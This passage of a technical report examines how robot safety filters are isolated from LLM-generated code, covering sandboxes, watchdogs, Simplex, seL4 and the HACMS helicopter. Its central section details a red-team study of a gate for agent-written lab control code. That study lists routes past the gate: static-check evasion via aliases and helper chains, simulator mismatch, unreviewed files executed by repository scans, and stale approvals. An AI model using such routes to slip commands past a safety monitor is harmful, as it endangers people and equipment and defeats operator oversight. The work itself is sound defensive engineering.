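| WebAssembly module | The code has its own block of memory and can call only functions that the host program supplies | The process, though not the filter's memory, and processor time |
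| Operating-system process | The operating system gives it separate memory and checks its permissions | The kernel, and any files and devices that its account may use |
| Container | The code also gets its own view of files, processes and networks | The kernel and the memory hardware |
| Virtual machine | The code runs on its own operating system | The hypervisor, which divides the computer between virtual machines, and the memory hardware |

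WebAssembly, a compact program format that first appeared in web browsers, suits the side-effect-free cost function from the previous section. The planner copies in a few numbers and gets one number back. The function cannot open a file or send a message unless the planner provides a way to do so. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes WebAssembly engines as deterministic and memory-safe. The main inconvenience is that language models usually write robot code in Python, which needs a whole interpreter inside the module and therefore runs more slowly. Having the model write the formula in a language that compiles directly to WebAssembly avoids this.

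Running the filter in an ordinary process of its own gives it separate memory, but programs under the same user account can usually edit each other's files and shut each other down. The generated code therefore needs its own account with few permissions. Tools such as gVisor add another check by intercepting a program's requests to the operating system. This slows each request, but a cost function that only does arithmetic makes hardly any requests.

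Containers add little overhead. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, compared a container and a virtual machine on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that they also used to fly a drone. Its processor cores were idle 98% of the time on average with either no sandbox or one container running, but only 82% of the time with a virtual machine. The virtual machine imitated an older type of processor in software, so the test probably overstates the overhead of virtual machines. Because containers share the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container. Chen and colleagues assume that this does not happen.

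Virtual machines can be fast enough for control when the hypervisor is small and the hardware supports virtualization. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran neural-network controllers in one virtual machine and safety code in another on the same chip. On their rover, the hypervisor gave only the safety machine access to the laser scanner and motors. The machines exchanged data through two one-way buffers, so the untrusted machine could read distances but not change them. More than 99% of round trips between the machines took 10 microseconds or less, which is at most 0.1% of a 10 ms control cycle and far less than STELP's average overhead.

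This arrangement takes more design work. Nesti and colleagues had to divide the network and USB ports between the two machines, which complicated both design and testing. The rover's safety machine also needed two processor cores, which the neural network then couldn't use. They also mention unexpected behavior from ROS 2, especially when it exchanged messages between the two machines.

### When generated code uses up the filter's time

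A program can defeat the filter by keeping it from running, without changing any of its data. Suppose the planner and the filter share one loop that repeats every 10 ms, and the generated cost code takes 50 ms to return. The filter misses five cycles while the motors continue with the last command, so a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 5 cm unchecked. If the code never returns when the wall robot from earlier sections is 1.5 m away and moving at the permitted 1.0 m/s, the robot hits the wall 1.5 seconds later.

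The best remedy is to run the filter in its own process, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the planner. At each cycle, the filter takes the newest nominal command and checks it against a fresh distance measurement. If the planner is late, the filter reuses the previous nominal command but still lowers the speed as the robot gets closer to the wall. Slow cost code then makes the robot perform worse, but the filter still enforces the limit.

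The filter also needs to detect when a command is too old to use. Nesti and colleagues built this check into their controller for a pendulum that balances upright on a rotating arm. A control task runs every 4 ms and a safety monitor every 2 ms. The monitor switches to a simple backup controller if the neural network has not delivered a fresh command. Over 10,000 samples, the trip to the neural network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, so the slowest had about 0.02 ms to spare. The measurements from the rover suggest that crossing between virtual machines accounts for very little of this time. Most of the variation probably comes from Linux and the neural-network software, which are designed for good average speed rather than a guaranteed maximum delay.

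Giving the filter a separate schedule helps only if the processor can run it on time. On a robot with four cores, an engineer can reserve one for the filter or confine the generated code to one of the others. The filter should also have a higher priority than the generated code, which must not have permission to raise its own priority.

Giving untrusted code its own processor core does not fully isolate it, because the cores can still share a connection to main memory. On a drone with four cores, Chen and colleagues confined the untrusted flight controller to a container with one core and ran a simpler controller outside it. They then started a program in the container that repeatedly read or wrote a large block of memory. The program used so much of the shared connection's capacity that the drone drifted and crashed.

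A second flight used MemGuard, an addition to the Linux kernel that counts each core's memory accesses. When a core uses up its budget for a short period, MemGuard holds it back until the next period. The drone wobbled under the same attack but stayed in the air. These were single demonstrations, but they are good evidence that a robot's engineer needs to budget memory bandwidth as well as processor time. Limiting how much memory a program may occupy doesn't prevent this problem, because a program can use up the bandwidth by repeatedly accessing a small block.

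### Setting a watchdog

A watchdog is a timer that acts when an expected signal fails to arrive. The filter can run a watchdog on the planner, and the motor driver can run one on the filter. The filter should send its signal at the end of each calculation, because a signal sent from a separate part of the program may continue after the filter has frozen.

The filter's formula shows how long the motor driver can afford to wait. Suppose that commands stop while the wall robot is moving at the highest permitted speed, v = α(d − 0.5). The robot covers a distance of vT before the watchdog reacts after T seconds, and needs another v²/(2a) to brake. To stop by the line at 0.5 m, it needs

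vT + v²/(2a) ≤ v/α, or T ≤ 1/α − v/(2a).

With α = 1 per second, a top speed of 2.0 m/s and braking of 2 m/s², the longest wait is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 seconds. With α = 2 per second, it would be zero, so the robot could cross the line after even one late command. The calculation assumes the obstacle stands still. Where people walk around, the watchdog should react after a few missed cycles.

In another test, Chen and colleagues flooded the channel that carried motor commands to the drone's trusted software, and the drone began to fly in widening circles. A second rule, which limited how far the drone's tilt and heading could depart from their targets, detected this, cut off the channel and switched to the simpler controller, after which the drone recovered. When the researchers shut down the untrusted controller in mid-flight, the rule on missing messages made the same switch.

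On a wheeled robot, the watchdog can respond by braking. A drone would fall if its motors stopped, so it needs another controller that can keep it in the air.

### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture is built around such a backup. A complex controller normally runs the machine but may be too complicated to verify. A safety controller does less but is simple enough to analyze thoroughly, and a decision module selects which one controls the motors. Generated code belongs in the complex controller.

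The difficult part is deciding when to switch, because the safety controller can recover only from some states. For their pendulum, Nesti and colleagues described the state x by two angles and two speeds, measured from the balanced position. They then calculated a matrix P such that the safety controller should recover from every state with

xᵀPx < 1.

The value on the left is zero when the pendulum is balanced and grows as it moves toward falling. The safety controller takes over when the value reaches 1 and returns control only when the value falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the safety controller brought it back to balance, and the neural network then resumed control. The calculation took less than 0.4 microseconds, so the switching rule adds almost no time to the control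 loop.

One bad command could still take the pendulum from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee requires predicting the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a decision rule that includes this prediction. Before accepting a command, the module checks what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. For generated code, the prediction is worth the computing time, because a search or an attacker may well produce a command more extreme than any in an ordinary test.

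The rover used a simpler rule, with three zones around obstacles. The safety code limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1.0 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The zones prevented a collision when the researchers sent the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safety code triggered a stop within one 100 ms scan.

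Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack by doubling the neural network's speed commands. The rover wove from side to side but finished the course, because the safety code slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall. They note that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. The false values arrived through the channel that the safety code inspects, as did the hostile pilot commands in the F-16 tests.

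The researchers made the side zones smaller than the front zone because the corridor was only about 2 m wide, and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They argued that smaller zones were sufficient because the neural network could never request more than 1 m/s. But the network was supposed to be untrusted, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover passed this one test, but a safety argument should not depend on how untrusted code normally behaves, so the safety code has to enforce the 1 m/s limit if the argument relies on it.

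Engineers disagree about how much of a Simplex system they must verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive proof for the backup controller, the monitor and the decision logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues take the second approach, replacing advance verification of the backup controller with checks while the system runs, and prove that the result is safe. In one case study, simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided colliding with others in their group, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. In principle, then, a language model could write even the backup controller, provided it could not alter or bypass the checks or the dynamics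 model they use.

### Moving the safety code to other hardware

In early Simplex designs, the complex controller, the safety controller and the decision module all ran as software on one computer, so if the operating system froze, the safety controller froze too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that such a system is safe only if the safety controller and the decision module execute correctly, and that the original design covers only faults in the complex controller.

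System-Level Simplex moves the safety controller and the decision module to a separate device. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues designed it to survive faults in the operating system and the main processor as well as in the controller (*The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, 2009). They introduced faults into a pendulum system, which withstood both controller and operating-system failures. They also applied the design to a pacemaker.

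*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) uses the same separation against attackers. Its example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers to run motors outside their safe speeds while operators saw normal readings. The safety controller and decision module are on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. Even an attacker with full administrative rights on the main computer can't change them. The protection depends on the chip being trustworthy and accessible only to authorized engineers, so a coding agent must not have the tools or permissions to reconfigure it.

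The chip also measures how long the control program takes and can detect changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. This check depends on conditions that Mohan and colleagues assume: programs are periodic, their timing is simple and predictable, and engineers install the rare updates in person. Generated code fits these assumptions poorly because a robot may run a new program for every request, and the program's running time may depend on what the camera sees. The hardware separation would still work on such robots, but the timing check would probably raise constant false alarms.

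Separate hardware can respond quickly. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes two units, one of which can take over the other's essential functions. With a control cycle of 4 ms, the system detected a failed unit, started the fallback on the other and restored its stored values within 5 ms. A robot at 1 m/s moves 5 mm in that time. The test used only 256 bits of stored state, and a controller with a detailed map of its surroundings would need longer to transfer that map.

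### The helicopter tests

The best-known test of isolation on a large vehicle was part of HACMS, a program by the US defense research agency DARPA to build vehicles that resist cyberattacks. Its main demonstration vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013, professional security testers hacked into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose.

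Engineers then rebuilt the most critical software around seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory, access rights and messages between programs). The helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight computer, ran seL4 with two partitions. One contained the security-critical code and the other ran the camera software on Linux, according to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*. The testers could install their own code in the Linux partition. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the testers also had the source code, the design documents and the results of the team's own analysis.

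In February 2017, the helicopter flew autonomously while under attack from malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA says two test pilots were on board.

These tests are stronger evidence than the rover's simulated attack because the attackers could run their own programs next to the protected code, much as a robot runs generated code next to its filter. They also show that not every part of a system has to be verified. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without comparable proofs, which Cofer and colleagues considered acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. A smaller quadcopter in the same program had a verified operating system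 on its flight computer as well. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since reported a first integration of seL4 into its aircraft mission software.

### What the isolation proofs cover

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code. Researchers have proved that this code meets its specification, using software that checks each step of the proof. For one family of ARM processors, the proof also covers the compiled program.

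A program on seL4 can use memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, which is a reference to an object together with the right to use it in certain ways. Further proofs show that no program can gain more access than the system's policy grants, or change data that the policy does not let it change. If the wall robot ran on seL4, its planner could hold the right to send nominal commands to the filter but no right to write to the filter's memory or to the motor driver. Even hostile generated code could not then change the 0.5 m margin through the kernel.

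A separate proof covers confidentiality, meaning that a program can't read another's data without permission. It excludes timing channels, in which a program infers information from how long operations take, but that gap matters more for secret keys than for a published speed limit. The proof about changes to data matters more for a filter, but it doesn't guarantee the filter enough processor time. Engineers can plan the schedule using worst-case execution times that researchers have calculated for the kernel itself, but they still have to assign the priorities and make sure the filter finishes on time.

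All these proofs assume that the hardware works as specified and that the system starts with the right permissions. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so an engineer could easily grant the wrong capability. The CAmkES tool generates this configuration from a description of the components and their connections, along with proofs that the result matches the description. These proofs can't detect a mistake in the description itself, such as a connection from the planner to the motor driver that an engineer added for debugging and forgot to remove. Cofer and colleagues say that most of the tool that assembled the helicopter project's final system was not formally verified, though the code for passing messages between programs on seL4 was.

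From the start, HACMS also excluded radio jamming, which its engineers could not prevent, and treated every command from an authorized user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. The camera software had no need to send flight commands, so the policy could deny it a route, but a robot's planner has to send nominal commands. The kernel delivers those commands whether or not they are safe, so the filter still has to check them.

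## What did a systematic test of one gate find?

In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues at Duke University and the University of Maryland attacked their own safeguard for model-written control code and published what got through, which few groups have done. They used a laboratory apparatus, not a robot. It traps charged atoms and molecules in an electric field and controls them with precisely timed laser pulses. The study is relevant to robots because the language model writes native control code and a separate gate enforces device limits, such as a cap on radio-frequency power.

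The code runs on ARTIQ, an open-source control system that dozens of research groups use (Riesebos and Brown, 2022, *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software*). At Duke, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a series of calibration experiments, from cooling the trapped particles to measuring how long a quantum state lasts. The agent sometimes needed advice from the operators, but the gate left it enough freedom to do real work. For example, when the operators asked for a faster cooling sequence, the agent replaced one that took about 80 milliseconds with one that took 19.

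### One script's path through the gate

Suppose a script raises a laser's drive amplitude from 0.1 to 0.6 of full scale in steps of 0.1, and the operator has limited that device to 0.5. The agent can send the script only to the gate, over a channel with no shell or port forwarding.

The gate first runs a static check, which parses the script and compares its function calls and imports with a deny-list of operations that could reach the host computer. The check also rejects scripts that it can recognize as branching on a measurement. The script in this example passes. The number 0.6 may not appear in its text, because a loop calculates each amplitude.

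Next, the gate runs the script on a separate computer with dax.sim, a simulator that replaces the real devices with software models. The simulator records every hardware operation the script would perform and its timing. This record, called a trace, shows six amplitude settings, the last of which is 0.6.

The gate then compares each operation in the trace with the limits for that device. These limits can cover frequencies, amplitudes, phases, output voltages and digital pulses. Since 0.6 exceeds 0.5, the gate blocks the whole script, and the agent has to revise it.

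If the new version stops at 0.5, the gate issues a token that permits one call with exactly these contents. A server passes the approved call to ARTIQ, the hardware carries it out, and the agent receives the results. No language model takes part in the gate's decision, so persuasive comments in the script have no effect on it.

The gate blocks a script by default when it can't complete its check. If the simulation computer is unreachable, or the configuration has no limits for a device the script uses, the decision goes to an operator, who can add the device with suitable limits or issue a token by hand.

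Some operations always need a person's approval, such as turning off the trap's radio-frequency field, which releases all the trapped particles. Instruments outside the simulator also need tokens issued by a person, which can permit a set number of uses and which the operator can revoke. The researchers restricted the most hazardous equipment further, so the gate rejects any script that operates the oxygen valve, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms.

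An audit log records every call and decision, and the software can only add to it. Operators can use the log to reconstruct the events that led to a harmful command, even when the agent's work spans many sessions, but the log can't stop such a command.

### How the researchers attacked it

The researchers designed the gate for an agent that makes mistakes or follows misleading text in a log file, but for the test they assumed an agent that deliberately tries to get past it. They ran 1,932 scripts against the version installed in Maryland, where the control hardware was live but no ion signals came back. A language model or a person wrote each script along with a prediction of how the gate would respond. About 250 more tests targeted internal interfaces, such as token handling, without using scripts.

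The gate approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set used to test whether it obstructs normal work. The researchers' breakdown of results appears to include this set in the 1,932 scripts, which would leave 1,301 others. If the 631 were a random sample of ordinary scripts, the true rate of false rejections would probably be below about 0.5%. But they covered only standard procedures such as cooling and spectroscopy, so the result is weak evidence of how the gate would handle unfamiliar tasks.

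The control scripts stayed within the limits and used only features that the simulator could represent. That probably explains the absence of false rejections better than the gate's fixed rules, to which Wang, Qi and colleagues attribute it. Fixed rules guarantee that the same script gets the same verdict each time, but they could also reject a legitimate script every time.

Some scripts passed the static check, but either they were not valid ARTIQ programs or the simulator couldn't represent them. The researchers recorded these separately because the gate never reached a verdict on them. They are harmless as long as the gate blocks by default, but each one could still take up someone's time in daily use.

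### What the gate always blocked

The study's central claim is that "every intended action that exceeds a configured limit is rejected". This held when a script set the value directly, expressed it in the hardware's own units, placed it inside a recorded pulse sequence, or built it up through loops and replays. Checking a trace works well here because all these methods produce the same kind of entry, a device and a number.

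The claim also covers the machinery around the check:

- No token worked twice, for a different tool or for two simultaneous calls.
- An approval for one script never carried over to a modified version.
- No test forged or erased an entry in the audit log.
- Operations that could wipe or shut down the control hardware stayed out of reach without an operator's token.

Because of the word "intended", the claim covers only what a script does through the ordinary high-level commands that the simulator models, not a write that reaches a device by a lower-level route. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory, states more broadly that the gate blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. That is true only if the scripts that got past the static check don't count as such requests, so the narrower claim is more reliable.

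The proportion of scripts the gate blocked would be a poor measure of its strength, because the researchers chose which weak points to probe and how often. They also attacked their own design, whereas professional security testers attacked the HACMS helicopter. A team that knows its system well can find problems that outsiders miss, but it may also overlook the same problems it overlooked when designing the system.

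### The three gaps that remain

The first gap is the static check, which has the usual weakness of a deny-list. The researchers regard this as a property of reviewing code in a general-purpose language rather than a bug they could fix. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) also concluded from the results that an attacker can evade this check.

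The second gap is the simulator's accuracy. The simulator does not reproduce every advanced feature of the device drivers, so the trace can differ from what the hardware does. The gate might then check a harmless value against the limits while the real device receives a larger one.

Riesebos and Brown built this simulator to help researchers test their software, and a safety gate is a more demanding use. In the version they described, simplified models replace the drivers, and scripts run as ordinary Python, although the real hardware accepts only a subset of the language. The simulator also can't reliably predict when the real processor will fall behind and try to schedule an event in the past. Across 14 experiments, the length of the simulated timeline matched the hardware's with an average accuracy of 97.9% when Riesebos and Brown chose the better of two settings for each type of experiment.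 That figure doesn't measure how often the simulated outputs match the real ones.

In that version, the script and the simulated drivers also shared one Python process. Running the simulation on a separate computer protects the apparatus, but the code under review still shares memory with the trace of its actions. A robot's gate should keep the trace in a process the generated code can't write to.

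The third gap is a route around the gate. When ARTIQ scans its repository of experiments, it can run an agent-written file that the gate has not yet reviewed. This is the most serious of the three gaps in principle, because the gate is supposed to be the only path to the hardware, but it should also be the easiest to close. The researchers left it open for now to keep the agent's work efficient. Robot software may well have similar paths, since development tools often load a file just to list its contents. Such tools should read generated files as text or load them in a sandbox.

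### What the gate leaves to the operator

Other approvals followed from decisions about who is responsible for what. The researchers don't consider these flaws, but each could cause an accident on a robot.

| Left to the operator | On the ion apparatus | A comparable case on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices have limits | The gate enforces limits only on the devices in its configuration | Nobody adds a new gripper to the list |
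| The limits themselves | Several channels can feed one laser beam, so their total power needs its own limit | Two arms each obey a force limit but crush an object between them |
| Settings from an earlier script | The gate checks only the outputs that the current script commands | One program leaves the arm extended, and the next drives through a doorway |
| Approvals under old limits | The operator must cancel them after tightening a limit | A program approved at 2.0 m/s runs again after the limit drops to 1.0 m/s |

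The study describes the first case in two ways. In its account of the design, the gate blocks a script that uses an undeclared device and sends the script to a person, but in its list of boundaries, commands on undeclared channels pass. The difference may depend on whether the channel appears in the simulated trace. Anyone building a similar gate should test this case directly, because only the first behavior fails closed.

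The researchers argue that the gate or an operator has already reviewed any settings from an earlier script. That review covers each setting by itself but not the combination. In the doorway example, both programs could pass review if the simulator always started with the arm folded, so the simulation should start from the robot's current state.

Old approvals are a problem because the gate skips the simulation when the agent resubmits a script it has already approved. The gate recognizes the script by a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents, which it stored at approval. The stored approval never expires. If the operator later tightens a limit, the gate doesn't detect the change or identify which approvals it affects, so the old script can still run with values that the new limit forbids.

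The researchers decided against simulating every stored script again after each change because this would be too slow during routine tuning. A cheaper solution is to store each approval under a fingerprint of three things together:

key = hash(script, limits of the devices it uses, simulator version).

When a relevant limit changes, the key no longer matches, and the gate simulates the script again the next time the agent submits it. Changes to unrelated devices don't trigger a new simulation, and the gate never re-simulates scripts that nobody uses again. This also applies the earlier principle that an approval should lapse when its limits change, without the operator having to remember.

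### The proposed allow-list

To strengthen the static check, the researchers propose replacing the deny-list with an allow-list of operations that the gate can simulate and compare with a limit. They acknowledge that the check would still be incomplete. The change would mostly shift the gate's errors from admitting unsafe code to rejecting unfamiliar code.

The test results support this proposal. Every device call in the control set used a directly named function, and the scripts imported only standard control and numerical libraries. Every evasion that the gate approved used at least one less direct form, such as an alias, a chain of helper functions or an unusual import. A list that excluded these forms would have rejected all of those evasions and accepted every control script.

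But the researchers found this pattern in scripts they had already collected, and they have not reported a test of the finished allow-list on new ones. An attacker who knew the list would look for a harmful combination of permitted operations. Legitimate code may also be more varied than the control set suggests. At Duke, the agent's later experiments called modules it had written for earlier ones, so a ban on helper code could obstruct ordinary work. One solution would be to review each module and approve only its exact contents. The researchers plan a long unattended run, which should show how often normal scripts use the excluded forms.

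An allow-list would not close the other two gaps. A permitted operation can still behave differently in the simulator, and a file that runs before review is never checked against the list.

### Why approval in advance is not enough for a robot

Much of the gate's design would work on a robot. A token tied to a program's exact contents would prevent the program from changing between approval and installation. Checking a program's behavior in simulation, and not just its text, would catch a loop that gradually raises the speed above the limit. The main difficulty is that a robot's next command usually depends on what its sensors have just measured.

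The ion gate simulates only one outcome for each measurement. Its simulated light detector, for example, always counts zero photons, so if a script treats bright and dark ions differently, the trace covers only the dark case. Wang, Qi and colleagues therefore limit the automatic guarantee to scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements. Their calibrations meet this condition because they fix every operation before the script reads a measurement. The agent responds to results between runs by writing a new script, which also goes through the gate.

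The earlier program that drives toward a table at 2.0 m/s until it is 0.6 m away shows what would go wrong on a robot. If the simulated distance sensor always returned zero, the loop would never start, the trace would contain only a stop command, and the gate would approve the program. If the sensor always returned 3 m, the loop would never end, and the gate would have to block the program. Neither run would resemble the real approach. The ion gate's static check would probably reject the program anyway because the program's first line branches on a measurement, but the same rule would exclude nearly every useful robot controller.

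Simulating every possible outcome quickly becomes impossible as measurements accumulate. If each measurement has two outcomes, 20 measurements give about a million paths, and 100 give about 10³⁰. A robot can take 100 sensor measurements in a second, and each can have many more than two values. When a measurement determines how many times a loop repeats, the number of paths isn't fixed in advance.

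A closed-loop simulation avoids frozen readings because the simulated distance shrinks as the simulated robot moves. Li, Li and colleagues used one to approve controller settings for machines that carry a thin sheet of material over rollers (*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, 2025). A language model proposes new settings, and the simulation tests whether commands stay within limits on size and rate of change, whether performance improves, and whether the worst error stays below a tolerance when properties such as friction vary. In one scenario, two rounds of changes reduced the tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a standard model predictive controller.

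Tests like these can reject many bad settings before they reach a machine, but they only cover the conditions someone chose to simulate. Li and colleagues write that their check ensures zero unsafe deployments, yet the "real system" in their experiments was also a simulation. Its disturbances were five times as strong as those in the model used for approval, so the results show some tolerance for error, but they don't show what would happen with a worn bearing or a torn sheet. The researchers list tests on physical machines as future work.

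The robot's limits also depend on its current state. The ion gate compares each command with a fixed number, but the permitted speed near a wall falls as the robot gets closer. Suppose a gate has approved a program that crosses an empty room at 2.0 m/s, and a person steps out 1.5 m in front of the robot. The program may keep commanding 2.0 m/s, which is within the fixed limit. With a fresh distance measurement, the filter from the wall example would immediately cut this to 1.0 m/s. If the person walks toward the robot, the filter also has to account for that movement.

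Approval in advance therefore can't replace a filter on each command. Checks between the steps of a plan, as in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, leave a similar but smaller gap, because they miss the commands sent within a step. The approach to the table is one step of about three seconds, during which a controller running a hundred times a second sends some 300 commands. *LabGuard* (2026), a system that turns written laboratory rules into monitors, checks individual actions before they run. It can block a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, even if the plan looked harmless.

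Penkov and colleagues also enforce limits while the machine runs. Their agent writes recipes for a machine that coats X-ray mirrors with layers a few nanometers thick. The agent's access key determines which operations it may request, and the machine's hardware-control software applies the same interlocks to the agent as to a human operator at the control panel. These interlocks don't depend on a simulation predicting the right path, but the researchers have not tested them against deliberate attack and don't claim they would withstand one.

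A robot also can't rely on approving a program and aborting it later if something goes wrong. On their machine, an abort took about 30 seconds to complete the shutdown, and the software reported the abort as accepted long before the machine was safe. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel about 30 m in that time.

Advance approval comes closest to being enough for an arm that repeats a fixed motion inside a locked cage. As in the ion calibrations, every command is known before the program starts, so one simulated run can cover them all. When the arm's motion depends on camera input, one run covers only one of many possible motions.

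## Can generated code cause a violation while the constraint layer stays intact?

Generated code can cause harm without altering or bypassing the constraint layer. A limit may be only a penalty that the rest of the objective outweighs. Several hard limits may conflict and leave no permitted command. The harm may be something no limit covers, or the limit may exist only as a sentence in the model's instructions. Locks, sandboxes and separate processors don't prevent these failures, because the code does only what it is allowed to do.

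### When the objective outweighs a penalty

Suppose a robot should stay at or below 1 m/s, and an engineer writes this as a soft constraint, with a penalty of 10 times the square of any excess speed. A language model writes the rest of the objective, which favors 2 m/s with a weight w. The optimizer then looks for the speed v that minimizes

w(v − 2)² + 10·max(0, v − 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

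v = (2w + 10)/(w + 10).

| Weight w chosen by the model | Speed with the penalty | Speed with a hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1 | 1.09 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 10 | 1.50 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 100 | 1.91 m/s | 1.00 m/s |

The penalty code works as written in every row. The excess speed is w/(w + 10), which is above zero for any positive weight w. A squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so a small violation adds almost no penalty, while going faster still improves the objective.

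Normalizing the model's weights so that they add up to 1 reduces the excess, provided the penalty's own weight stays out of the calculation. Dividing both 100 and 10 by their sum only scales the whole objective, so the robot still moves at 1.91 m/s. If the engineer normalizes only the model's weights, a single speed term gives 1.09 m/s whatever weight the model gave it. Capping each weight at 1 has a similar effect, although ten terms that all favor 2 m/s would together act like one term with w = 10.

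Neither method controls what is inside a term. If the model writes speed in centimeters per second, its term becomes (100v − 200)², which is 10,000 times as large as (v − 2)². A weight of 1 then acts like a weight of 10,000, and the robot moves at 1.999 m/s.

A penalty proportional to the excess, instead of its square, can hold the speed at exactly 1.0 m/s. With a penalty of 10(v − 1), this works for any w up to 5, because the penalty for going faster then outweighs the gain. But w = 100 still gives 1.95 m/s. A penalty can therefore act as a hard limit only while the objective's slope stays below a known bound, and the engineer doesn't know the slope of a formula the model hasn't written yet. Moving the limit from the objective to the optimizer's constraints or the safety filter solves this. The weights then affect only the robot's speed within the limit.

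Policies trained in advance have the same weakness. Some training methods limit the expected cost of violations, but Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, point out that this still permits rare, catastrophic failures. A limit of 0.01 expected collisions per run, for example, allows an average of one collision per hundred runs.

Raising the penalty during training doesn't reliably fix this either. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. Without a penalty, the drone broke a limit in 82.8% of training steps. A penalty of 0.1 per violation reduced this to 67.0%, but a penalty of 1 gave 74.5%, and training didn't converge with larger penalties.

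### When no command is permitted

Hard limits can contradict each other. Suppose an arm must move at 0.3 m/s or more to keep up with a conveyor belt, but at 0.1 m/s or less because a person is within reach. No speed satisfies both. If the task code requests 0.5 m/s, the filter could respond in several ways:

| Response | Command | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Relax both limits equally | 0.2 m/s | The arm breaks both limits by 0.1 m/s |
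| Relax only the belt limit | 0.1 m/s | The arm falls behind the belt, but the limit that protects the person holds |
| Stop | 0 | The same, if the arm can hold its load while standing still |
| Use a backup controller | For example, a retreat at 0.1 m/s | The arm abandons the task in a way that engineers can test beforehand |
| Pass the nominal command through | 0.5 m/s | The arm moves at five times the limit near the person |

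Engineers usually relax a limit with a slack variable, which lets the command exceed the limit by some amount in return for a penalty. This makes the limit a soft constraint again. Even if the penalty for exceeding the person's limit is weighted ten times as heavily as the penalty for missing the belt's, squared penalties give a compromise of about 0.12 m/s. Ranking the limits and relaxing only the lower-ranked one is safer.

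Slack is still common because it guarantees that the filter's optimizer finds an answer. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used it for the limits on the drone's position, speed and tilt. With their filter active, the drone still broke a limit in about 0.22% of training steps in simulation, though it broke none in the final evaluation.

Passing the nominal command through is the worst response, and it can happen by accident. If the optimizer finds no solution, careless code may keep the last value it had, which is the unfiltered nominal command. A search for fast controllers would then favor any candidate that happens to trigger the contradiction, because the filter no longer restricts it. A missing solution should therefore always start the fallback.

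Limited actuators can leave the filter without a solution even when the rules are consistent. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that control barrier functions don't guarantee that commands stay within the actuators' limits. For example, the wall robot needs 1.0 m to stop from 2.0 m/s. If a person steps out and the edge of the protected zone is now 0.4 m ahead, no available command can keep the robot out of the zone. Under full braking it enters at about 1.5 m/s, which is a violation but far better than continuing at 2.0 m/s.

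To avoid such states, the drone's filter plans 20 steps ahead. It accepts a command only if the drone can then reach, within its actuator limits, a set of states where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. If such a plan exists now, one also exists at the next step, because the drone can follow the rest of the same plan and then switch to the known controller. This property, called recursive feasibility, depends on the dynamics model's errors staying within the assumed bounds and on the safety limits not changing, so a person who appears without warning can still break it.

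Oh and colleagues used a simpler version of the F-16 filter for a simulated car. It also accepts an action only if a simulated fallback then brings the car to a known safe state, such as standing still. The car committed no violations during training in either of two tasks, across five random seeds. A second filter, which replaced the simulation with a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations.

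A walking robot can't always stop safely, so its fallback is harder to build. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a touchdown game in which a robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their filter searches for the action closest to the requested one that a learned critic rates as safe, and uses a learned fallback policy if the search fails. The robots avoided violations in 90.0% of simulated games, so a learned fallback can help a lot but shouldn't be the only protection near people. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to when and how a filter should bring in its fallback.

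### When no limit describes the harm

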